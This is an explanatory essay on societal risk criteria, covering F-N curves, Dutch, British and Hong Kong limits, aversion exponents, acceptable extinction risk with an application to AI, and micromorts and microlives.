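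Ale traces the national limit on individual risk to the sea dikes. After a flood killed almost 2,000 people in 1953, a committee proposed dikes so high that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. The yearly chance of a dike collapsing was a tenth of that, and the chance of a given person drowning was a tenth again, which gives the limit of 1 in a million a year. Like the benchmark for core damage, this round number has more than one justification. *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil, 2012) also derives it as 1% of the natural death risk of Dutch children aged 10 to 14.

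The limit on societal risk grew out of a rule for filling stations that sold LPG. After a tanker exploded at one in 1978, without hurting anyone, the chief environmental inspector told his staff to refuse permits unless a station had no houses within 25 metres of its tank or filling point, at most two between 25 and 50 metres, and at most fifteen between 100 and 150 metres. Combining that rule with the limit on individual risk gave a reference point of 10 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials drew a line through this point so that the permitted frequency fell steeply as the number of deaths rose.

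Britain's criterion is a single point on the F-N graph. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed to treat an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on the risk people had been prepared to tolerate around Canvey Island.

At the imaginary plant, accidents that kill 50 or more people happen 25 times in a million years, an eighth as often as the British point permits, so the plant would pass in Britain. It would fail in the Netherlands, because accidents that kill ten or more happen 125 times in a million years, more than twelve times as often as the Dutch point permits.

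Hong Kong's government issued interim risk guidelines in 1988, adopted them formally in 1993 and added them to its planning standards in 1994, according to *The Environment*, a chapter in an official report. An earlier version of the chapter gives a limit on individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the Dutch limit, and says that larger accidents must be rarer. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* includes the resulting graph for societal risk.

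### Binding or advisory

None of these three places now has a societal criterion that automatically stops a project. Hong Kong's guidelines are meant to focus decisions, and officials may depart from them with sufficiently senior approval. In Britain, HSE advises local planning authorities, which weigh its advice against other considerations. O'Donnell, an HSE official, wrote in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) that Britain still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major chemical sites exceeded its criterion point. It was still testing ways to include societal risk in its planning advice, which then took no account of how many people already lived around a site.

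Parliament made the Dutch societal limit non-mandatory in the 1990s, as Schork and colleagues report, and authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. After an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 22 people in 2000, a new decree restated the criteria. The societal limit was still only an "orientation value", while the individual limit of 1 in a million was binding for homes and other vulnerable buildings.

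The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, keeps the individual limit. But the Dutch fire service's factsheet *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that the act no longer prescribes an F-N curve. An authority that licenses a hazardous activity must still consider the chance of an accident killing ten or more people. It may calculate the curve, ask the applicant to do so, or instead use "attention areas", which are zones around the activity where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors.

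The main reason for the change was that the curve had not helped the people who had to use it. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety specialists, cites an evaluation which found that the curve did not match how officials and citizens thought about danger. Planners also tended to calculate it late, as a check on a finished plan. *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a 2026 draft decree from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, adds that some useful precautions never affected the calculation, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard.

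A drawback of the new method is that it mostly ignores how likely each accident is. The 2020 plan was to draw each area around the farthest-reaching accident with a chance above roughly 1 in a billion a year. A fire expected once in a century and a fire expected once in a million years would therefore produce the same area if they reached equally far.

The quality of the calculations may be another reason for caution. In *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), the Dutch public health institute RIVM notes that the models of leaks and gas clouds rest on a limited number of experiments, often small ones, whose results analysts extend to other substances and far larger releases. RIVM considers the method good enough for setting zone distances uniformly.

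### The objection to criterion lines

A criterion line is a line on the graph that a plant's curve must stay below at every N. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that this test can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, though they did not object to drawing the curve itself.

The test can lead to unreasonable decisions because it depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it by the most. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows how much this can leave out. Suppose the line permits accidents that kill at least one person at a frequency of 1 in 100 a year, at least ten people at 1 in 1,000, and so on in proportion. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 10,000 years just meets the criterion, with 0.01 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve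 touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, also just meets it, but has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many. If the first plant's accident became 10% more frequent, the regulator would have to reject that plant but could still approve the second.

For the inconsistency, Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use two systems and a line that permits N or more deaths at a frequency of 1/N a year. (The frequencies are absurdly high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) System 1 kills 10 people once in 10 years and system 2 kills 100 people once in 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together, the combined limit should be the sum of the two, or 2/N, and the pair should again be exactly at the limit. To check, one divides the combined frequency by the combined limit at each death toll:

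- At 10 deaths: (0.1 + 0.01) ÷ (2/10) = 0.55
- At 100 deaths: 0.01 ÷ (2/100) = 0.5

The pair reaches only 55% of its limit, because the two systems come closest to the line at different points. If both accidents become 80% more frequent, each system is 80% over its own limit and a regulator that assesses them separately must refuse both, but together they reach 99% of the pair's limit and pass. Two companies that owned one system each would lose their permits, while one company that owned both would keep them, although the danger to the public is the same.

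Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise a weighted sum. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each death toll by a weight for how bad that toll is, then adds the results. If the weight is simply the number of deaths, the sum is expected fatalities. Sums avoid the inconsistency because two systems that are each exactly at their limit are always exactly at the combined limit when taken together.

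Defenders of the lines reply that a single number leaves out too much. O'Donnell called the F-N curve the generally accepted way to present societal risk, with no significant disadvantages, and considered expected deaths less informative and hard to interpret. At the imaginary plant, if the worst chlorine leak were ten times as likely as the analysts thought, the total would rise from 8,700 to 22,200 deaths per million years. Unlike the total, the curve would show that the whole increase came from one rare and poorly understood accident.

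Weighted sums can be inconsistent too, if they give extra weight to large accidents and planners assess projects one at a time. Suppose the weight is the square of the death toll, and a developer wants to house 100 people where one explosion would kill them all. As a single application, the project scores 100² = 10,000 times the explosion's frequency. If the developer splits it into ten applications for ten people each, a tactic O'Donnell calls "salami slicing", the total score is 10 × 10² = 1,000 times the frequency.

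In 2009, HSE proposed comparing a site's curve with several lines as a first guide to its advice, and looking at expected deaths as well. That seems a fair answer to the objection as long as crossing a line only leads to further questions. It would fail if officials had to refuse a permit whenever a curve crossed a line. The inconsistency is a good reason not to base a decision on one point of the curve, though the curve is still worth drawing.

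### Extinction on the same axes

An F-N graph can show any death toll, including 8 billion. If AI could cause extinction and no other deaths, its curve would be a flat line from N = 1 to N = 8 billion, because an accident that kills everyone also kills at least 1 person, or at least 50. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the height of the line is 1 in 100 a year for the high input and 1 in 1,250 a year for the low one.

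| | 50 or more deaths (British point) | 10 or more deaths (Dutch point) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted frequency | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| High input | 50 times too frequent | 1,000 times too frequent |
| Low input | 4 times too frequent | 80 times too frequent |

These figures are lenient towards AI because they count extinction as an accident that kills only 10 or 50 people. However, they also compare the risk from all AI worldwide with a limit for a single plant, which makes AI look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

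Forecasters could supply the intermediate points that a real curve needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey already includes questions about events with at least 50 deaths and about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. If it added a few more thresholds and dropped $100 billion in damage as an alternative to deaths, the answers could be plotted as an F-N curve. The curve would be based on judgement, whereas a chemical plant's is based partly on failure rates, but it would at least distinguish people who fear many medium-sized accidents from people who fear one enormous one.

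Counting only the deaths within one country would make little difference when applying HSE's point to extinction. British officials would record about 70 million deaths instead of 8 billion, but at the same frequency. Every country that applied the point to its own residents would get the same result. However, a country would often have no power over the developer, whereas HSE can inspect a British chemical plant.

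### What counts as one installation

The criteria for a chemical plant apply to everything inside its fence. A pipeline may run past dozens of towns, so regulators had to decide what length of pipeline the criteria should cover. Schork and colleagues describe two solutions. Dutch analysts assessed the worst kilometre in each municipality. British guidance averages the risk over the stretch that could affect a community and applies HSE's criteria to each kilometre, on the grounds that one kilometre exposes the public to about as much risk as a medium-sized chemical site.

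Averaging accident frequency over a pipeline's length can hide a dangerous stretch. Suppose a pipeline runs for six kilometres through a town, and the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is an average of 200 per million years for each kilometre. Five of the kilometres have a frequency of 60, and the sixth, beside a school, has 600. The average is 150, so the pipeline passes. Schork and colleagues point out that a limit per kilometre also doesn't limit the risk from the whole pipeline, since a line a hundred times longer may have a hundred times as many accidents.

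An AI model is even harder to divide into units, because thousands of computers in many countries can run identical copies of it. The choice of unit would greatly affect the total risk allowed. In the next table, the numbers of units are invented, every unit has HSE's allowance of 1 in 5,000 a year, and the units' accidents are assumed to be separate events.

| What counts as one installation | Number in the world | Accidents killing 50 or more that the rule would permit |
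|---|---|---|
| A running copy of a model | 1,000,000 | 200 a year |
| A data centre | 500 | 1 in 10 years |
| A model | 100 | 1 in 50 years |
| A developer | 20 | 1 in 250 years |
| All AI | 1 | 1 in 5,000 years |

Giving each copy of a model its own F-N limit would be absurd, partly because the limits would add up to a huge total. Copies also share the same flaws, so what looks like a million small independent risks may be one large risk, just as two generators can fail together if they run on the same bad diesel. Data centres have clear physical boundaries, but moving a model between them does not change what it might do, and if each site had its own limit, a company could gain a second allowance by splitting its work between two sites.

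Treating each model as an installation accounts better for the shared flaws. But developers release new versions often, and a limit per model would reward them for splitting one product into several. The developer is probably the most workable unit, since all its models depend on the same staff, security and testing. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because other people can alter and run them, and a rule would have to specify whose limit the altered copies count toward.

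### Sharing a total limit

Even a limit on each developer's risk would not cap the total risk. If all 1,400 British chemical sites were exactly at HSE's point, the country could expect an accident killing 50 or more people about every three and a half years. Planners can accept this because most sites are far below the point and each town is near only a few of them. But everyone on Earth would be exposed to the risk from every developer of dangerous AI. The closest precedent is Canvey Island, where HSE assessed a cluster of sites together because the same people lived beside all of them.

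A shared limit would have to follow Evans and Høj's consistency rule, under which the separate limits add up to the total at every death toll. If governments set a limit for all AI of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents killing 50 or more people, twenty developers with equal shares would each get 1 in 100,000. A twenty-first could start only if the others gave up part of their shares. Equal shares would also be odd if one developer trained the world's most capable models and another made software for sorting post. Governments could auction the shares or tie them to capability, but either method would favour some companies over others, and no chemical regulator has had to make such a choice.

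The addition also assumes that each accident can be attributed to one developer. Two companies' systems might cause a disaster together, or competition might lead both to cut their testing. Neither risk would appear in full if each company assessed only its own systems.

A criterion line would have the same problem as with the two systems. Two developers that were both over their limits might pass after a merger, if one was closest to the line for small accidents and the other for large ones. Capping expected deaths would avoid this, but a 1 in a billion yearly chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths a year, about 900 times as many as at the imaginary chemical plant. Whether a developer met the cap would therefore depend almost entirely on its probability of causing extinction, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

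The diffuse loss of life satisfaction cannot be plotted on a standard F-N curve, whose horizontal axis starts at one death. The axis can measure something other than deaths, as it does in Farmer's graph, so one could plot the loss as 5 million points of life satisfaction with a frequency of once a year. No regulator has a criterion for such a graph, and the plotted point would not show how the loss was spread among users.

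## Extra weight on large death tolls, and where the criteria stop

A criterion line on an F-N graph has a slope, which reflects how much worse its designers consider one large accident than several small ones. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text from a Dutch technical university, gives the general equation for such a line:

F = C / Nᵃ

F is the highest yearly frequency the line permits for accidents that kill N or more people, and C is the value of F when N is 1. The aversion exponent, a, sets how fast F must fall as the death toll rises. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, the value the Dutch use, it must be a hundred times rarer.

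The Dutch line has a C of 1 in 1,000 a year, so it passes through 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year. The table compares it with a line that has an exponent of 1 and passes through the same point.

| Deaths (N) | Permitted frequency if a = 1 | Permitted frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
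| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The steeper line is a hundred times stricter for an accident that kills 1,000 people, but ten times more lenient for an accident that kills one person. How strict a rule is overall depends on both the exponent and C.

An exponent of 1 counts as neutral because F × N is the same everywhere on the line. A plant with only one possible accident is then allowed the same number of expected deaths whatever the size of that accident. Hong Kong's approach also uses an exponent of 1, so it is neutral in this sense. *The Environment* describes it as "risk aversion" because the acceptable frequency falls as the consequences grow.

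### Why a large accident might deserve extra weight

The usual reason is that the public reacts more strongly to one explosion that kills 1,000 people than to 1,000 fatal car crashes. There are also practical reasons. A disaster can overwhelm local hospitals, and a town that loses 1,000 people in a day has fewer people for years afterwards than one that loses them gradually.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent took it as a principle that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. He supported this by comparison with insurance. People pay more for insurance than they get back on average, because a large loss hurts them more than in proportion to its size. The comparison is imperfect, because losing your last £1,000 is worse than losing your first, while the hundredth victim of an explosion loses no more than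 the first.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences had a mathematical reason. It proposed to limit the country's average yearly deaths plus three times their standard deviation, a measure of how far the toll in any year tends to stray from the average. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. (TU Delft's own table gives about 0.1 for both, because its formula treats the 100 deaths as independent instead of simultaneous.)

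If a rare accident has a yearly probability p and always kills N people, the standard deviation is close to N × √p. Limiting it to some level L gives:

N × √p ≤ L, so p ≤ L² / N²

The exponent of 2 comes from the squaring. For 1,000 similar installations and a national allowance of 3, the committee's rule gives a C of 1 in 1,000, the same as in the Dutch line. However, this match depends on choosing the right inputs, and officials drew the line from the rule for LPG filling stations. The committee also built in an aversion to large death tolls from the start by counting the standard deviation three times. If it had limited only the average, the exponent would have been 1.

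### The case against

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff objected to every exponent, including 1. They argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths can describe an accident's impact on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble.

The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, killed no one, so raising its death toll to any power still gives zero. Yet it changed how Americans regulated nuclear power and what they thought of it. A train crash may kill dozens of people without teaching anyone anything new about trains. The argument is hard to turn into a rule, since a regulator licensing a plant does not know what its accidents would signal. But it undermines the idea that an exponent of 2 measures public concern.

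Lichtenstein and other colleagues later also argued that public decision makers had a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible, which implies an exponent of 1. When money is short, giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to more deaths. Suppose a county can afford to repair either a weak dam, which would kill 100 people once in 1,000 years, or a bad road junction, which kills one person every two years. The dam causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the junction 0.5. If the county squares the death tolls, the dam scores 100² ÷ 1,000 = 10 and the junction still scores 0.5. The county repairs the dam, and on average four more people die each decade than if it had repaired the junction.

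### What people choose in experiments

If an exponent above 1 is meant to reflect what the public wants, experiments should be able to detect that preference. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. Neither group was averse to the larger accidents.

In an avalanche experiment, people played a hazard manager who could protect only one of two roads. The roads differed in how often avalanches struck and how many deaths to expect, and each person decided three such cases. On average, lay people chose as if the exponent were below 1. Someone with that preference would rather stop an avalanche that kills one person every ten years than one that kills ten people every hundred years. The lay people seemed to care more about whether anyone would die than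 about how many. Abrahamsson and Johansson had found the same tendency among Swedish hazard managers in 2006.

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed research from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against aversion to catastrophes than for it. They also explained why such aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose a village of 100 people must choose between one certain death and a 1% chance that everyone dies. Both options mean one expected death. A villager who is averse to catastrophe prefers the certain death. But that leaves one family bereaved and the others untouched, so a villager who cares about equality might prefer the 1% chance, where everyone shares the same fate.

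Some of these results may come from numbness to large numbers rather than a considered view. In the 1990s, Slovic and other psychologists asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease put 15,000 people at risk, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it put 290,000 at risk, the median was about 100,000, as if each life counted for less when more people were at risk. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found that people's fear of a risk stops increasing once the death toll reaches around 100.

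People seem to have similar trouble with tiny probabilities. In two more experiments, people made choices that carried a small chance, as low as 1 in 10,000, of losing all their points and, with them, a cash bonus. Most seemed not to distinguish between tiny probabilities or to care how large the loss was. They avoided an option that could end in disaster when the other could not, but gambled heavily when both could.

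Numbness to large death tolls is a reason to calculate the harm rather than rely on intuition, so regulators needn't copy the public's choices. Rheinberger's tasks also went no higher than 100 deaths, and people might feel differently about 100,000. But a regulator who chooses an exponent of 2 can't defend it by saying the public wants it.

### The line at 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong's criterion line has an exponent of 1 until it reaches 1,000 deaths at a frequency of 1 in a million a year. There it drops vertically to 1 in a billion. Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, explain that the government paid special attention to large accidents because the city has nearly 6,900 people per square kilometre and little flat land. The vertical line keeps hazardous plants away from dense housing, and new housing away from the plants.

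To get below 1 in a billion, an operator usually has to store less of the dangerous material or move it away from people, because adding another valve isn't enough. Hong Kong's government moved an explosives depot from an island near the urban area to caverns in a bay that nobody can reach by land. It also plans to make chlorine on demand at waterworks instead of storing it in drums.

Hung and Lee call a frequency below 1 in a billion a year "effectively non-credible". So the vertical line means "never allowed" only for accidents that officials regard as possible, and the method doesn't cover anything rarer. In contrast, for very rare dam failures that could kill more than 1,000 people, the US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines call for an official review of the dam's benefits and risks instead of a refusal.

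A floor on frequency applies no matter how many people an event would kill. Just below 1 in a billion a year, Hong Kong's graph would treat both an accident that kills 1,000 people and human extinction as non-credible, although extinction causes 8 million times as many expected deaths at the same frequency.

Even deciding that an accident is non-credible can require a calculation. In 2002 Hong Kong's environment department approved a depot for aviation fuel near a steel mill. In the risk assessment, analysts identified an accident in which a tank suddenly lost all its fuel, which could spill over the surrounding wall and kill people at the mill. They judged this so unlikely that they did not quantify it. The mill's owner argued that the project's official brief required them to quantify every accident that might kill someone. The owner lost in two courts, then won in 2006 in the Court of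 Final Appeal, which quashed the permit.

### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

Nothing in the equation stops at 1,000, so one can calculate the frequency of human extinction that each criterion would permit. HSE's criterion is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, so extending it requires an assumption about the exponent. With an exponent of 1, C is 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01, and the permitted frequency at 8 billion deaths is:

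0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

That is about 1.2 in a trillion a year, or once in 800 billion years. The Dutch line gives 0.001 ÷ (8 billion)², or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, which is one extinction in several trillion times the age of the universe (about 14 billion years).

The two figures differ by a factor of 80 billion. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British point, and the remaining factor of 160 million comes from the different exponents. Most of the difference therefore depends on an exponent that officials chose for filling stations and that experimenters have tested on up to 100 deaths.

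A few writers have asked directly what chance of extinction would be acceptable. Kent asked this about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group used this kind of evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called the result "safe and stringent".

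Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. A second group of physicists had said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent stressed that these figures were upper bounds and that the real risk might well be zero.

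He took a better standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which set a limit of 1 in a million on the yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this limit to 6 billion deaths with an exponent of 1 gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then added future people. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

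*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) started from three duties instead of an existing safety rule. The duties were to be fair to future generations, to let humanity finish what it has begun, and to keep humanity's options open. All three led to an acceptable risk of human extinction of 10⁻²⁰ or less.

| Basis | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
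|---|---|
| HSE's point, a = 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| Tonn | 10⁻²⁰ |
| HSE's point, a = 2 | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ a year |
| Kent, counting future people | 10⁻²² a year |
| Dutch line | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year |

The Dutch line is close to Kent's stricter figure by coincidence, because the line squares the number of people alive today, whereas Kent counts people not yet born.

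Other people have accepted much higher risks. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by the fact that everyone dies eventually.

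He partly accepted another objection, that his limits ignore benefits. A physics experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. The objection is stronger for AI, because its developers expect it to cure diseases. An F-N line has no term for benefits.

Both inputs for AI are far above every figure in the table. The high input, 1 in 100 a year, is 8 billion times the most lenient figure, and the low input is 640 million times that figure. The low input comes to 0.8% for the decade, which is about 2,700 times even Compton's 3 in a million.

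### Whether anyone could prove that a risk is so small

Suppose that a developer claimed to meet the most lenient limit in the table. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a calculation alone should not convince anyone. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters also includes the possibility that the argument has a flaw:

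P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report estimates the risk at 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the second term is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

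A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the calculations. Experts in the physical sciences also make serious mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

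In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider reports. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected calculation put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, which would just satisfy HSE's point with an exponent of 1. But the original strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had called even a 1 in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" for a catastrophe on this scale.

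More precise calculations do not solve the problem. In a talk about black holes, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which would satisfy every row of the table. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much higher than the estimated probability.

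Critics could reply that an unknown flaw might also mean the risk is lower than the report says. That is true of a mid-range estimate, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can hardly get any lower. Critics could also object that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal.

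Independent arguments help. Mangano's analysis had three layers. The first was that black holes should evaporate. The second was that, if they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge. The third was that, if they could lose it, either they would grow too slowly to matter or old stars would already have been destroyed. Suppose each argument for a system's safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if they all fail. Three independent arguments would then be enough to meet the British figure with an exponent of 1, and seven would be enough for the Dutch one. But such arguments tend to share assumptions. Kent made this point about the colliders, where the evidence from the Moon depended partly on the same physics as the theoretical case.

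The theory behind AI safety arguments is much weaker than particle physics, so nobody could now show that an advanced AI system meets any of these limits. It is far easier to show that AI fails them. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that all the arguments for a danger from AI are wrong and that the danger is zero, but accepts the low input for the remaining 0.1%. The risk is then 8 in 10 million a year, still 640,000 times the most lenient figure in the table.

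People who distrust estimates of extinction risk sometimes compare them to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone describes a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that when a choice is unavoidable, decision makers have to use rough expert judgements because they have nothing better. Both points are fair, but rough judgements can't support precise limits. In practice, it would be hard to tell a limit of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, and the difference between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²³ could never affect what an inspector does.

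### What a death toll leaves out

The practical reasons for an exponent above 1 mostly concern the survivors of an accident. They crowd the hospitals, lose confidence in the industry and take the accident as a sign of future trouble. Extinction leaves no survivors, so these reasons can't explain why it would be worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

The better explanation is the loss of everyone who would have lived later, but the F-N graph measures harm only in deaths. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would appear at 7.92 billion deaths, very close to extinction at 8 billion. The Dutch line would allow it only 2% more often than extinction. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet stayed fit for life. Anyone who answers yes must explain the difference by something other than the number of deaths.

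Extending the axis to include Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would lower the British figure with an exponent of 1 to 10⁻¹⁹ a year, and the Dutch one to 10⁻³⁷. These numbers depend on guesses about the next billion years and on whether anyone is harmed by never being born, a moral question that safety rules have not had to answer. The British guidance on radioactive waste says that future people deserve at least as much protection as people alive now, but it protects people who will one day live near the waste, not people who are never born. Kent thought that both they and we would lose something, but admitted that each view was difficult to defend.

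## Micromorts and microlives for a single person's risk

F-N curves help officials who decide for a whole town, but someone deciding whether to ride a motorbike mainly wants to know their own chance of dying. That chance is usually too small to picture, so it is easier to grasp when counted in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a sport kills 10 of every million people who try it, trying it carries a risk of 10 micromorts.

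### Howard's black pill

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, defined the micromort in a 1980 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined offering a man money to take a black pill that might kill him instantly and painlessly. For a 25-year-old who spends $20,000 a year, his model gave a price of $243 for taking a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, or 100 micromorts.

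For small risks, the price is proportional to the risk, so the man can multiply the number of micromorts by $2.43. Howard thought this fixed price was valid up to about 1,000 micromorts. For much larger risks, the price rises faster than the risk, and at a 10.3% chance of death it becomes infinite, so no amount of money would persuade the man to take the pill. Howard chose a tiny unit partly to stress that the fixed price applied only to small risks. He said people face larger risks mainly in medicine, when a doctor recommends an operation, and might then need the full model.

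The micromorts for an activity are the number of deaths divided by the number of people, trips or miles, multiplied by a million. Howard calculated them for American accidents in 1966. The average person's risk was 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles, 100 from falls, and 580 from all accidents, or 1.6 a day. A listener at his talk objected that about 90% of people who died in falls were 65 or older, so the figure for falls was far too high for a man of 25. Howard agreed that people should adjust such averages to their own circumstances.

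*Estimating everyday risk* (Keage and Loetscher, 2018) lists micromorts for 20 activities. The table gives some of them, with two background risks for comparison.

| Exposure | Micromorts |
|---|---|
| 7 miles by motorbike, 28 by bicycle or 333 by car | 1 |
| One day's risk of a fatal accident | About 1 |
| Running a marathon | 7 |
| A skydive, or a general anaesthetic | 10 |
| One day's risk of death from any cause, average American | About 24 |
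| Giving birth | 120 |
| A BASE jump (parachuting from a cliff or building) | 430 |
| Climbing Everest | 12,000 |

The American figure comes from about 3 million deaths a year among 340 million people, so it is an average over all ages. An old person with five years left to live might have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying tomorrow, which is 200 micromorts. Keage and Loetscher also put coal mining at 430 micromorts and commercial fishing at 1,020. They don't state a period, but both figures are presumably for a year's work.

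### Half an hour of life

The micromort is a poor unit for cigarettes because they hardly ever kill anyone on the day they are smoked. Spiegelhalter (2012) proposed the microlife for slow harms like this in *Using speed of ageing and “microlives” to communicate the effects*. A microlife is half an hour of life expectancy, or about a millionth of the time left to a young adult who can expect to live another 57 years.

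His calculation starts from a hazard ratio, the factor by which a habit multiplies a person's yearly risk of death. One study found a ratio of 1.13 for people who ate an extra portion of red meat every day. Applied to British death rates from age 35 onwards, that ratio lowers a man's life expectancy by about a year, from 80 to 79. A 35-year-old man would therefore lose one of his remaining 45 years, which is about half an hour a day when spread evenly. For modest ratios, each 10% increase in the yearly risk of death takes away roughly one microlife a day.

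By the same method, smoking two cigarettes takes away one microlife, as does each day of being 5 kg overweight. The first 20 minutes of exercise each day add two. Men lose about four a day compared with women. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day loses 10 microlives, as if they were ageing 29 hours every day.

These figures are averages over whole lifetimes and populations, and Spiegelhalter warned that they come from comparing groups of people. Meat eaters may differ from other people in ways that the studies did not fully adjust for, so a man who gives up burgers might not regain the half-hours.

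Spiegelhalter's Cambridge group explained on its website, Understanding Uncertainty, how the two units are related. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of losing all the life that remains, so it shortens a young adult's life by one microlife on average. For someone with 40 years left, the average loss is about 21 minutes. But a motorcyclist who gets home safely carries none of that ride's risk into the next day, while the microlives a smoker loses add up.

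### Popular but not official

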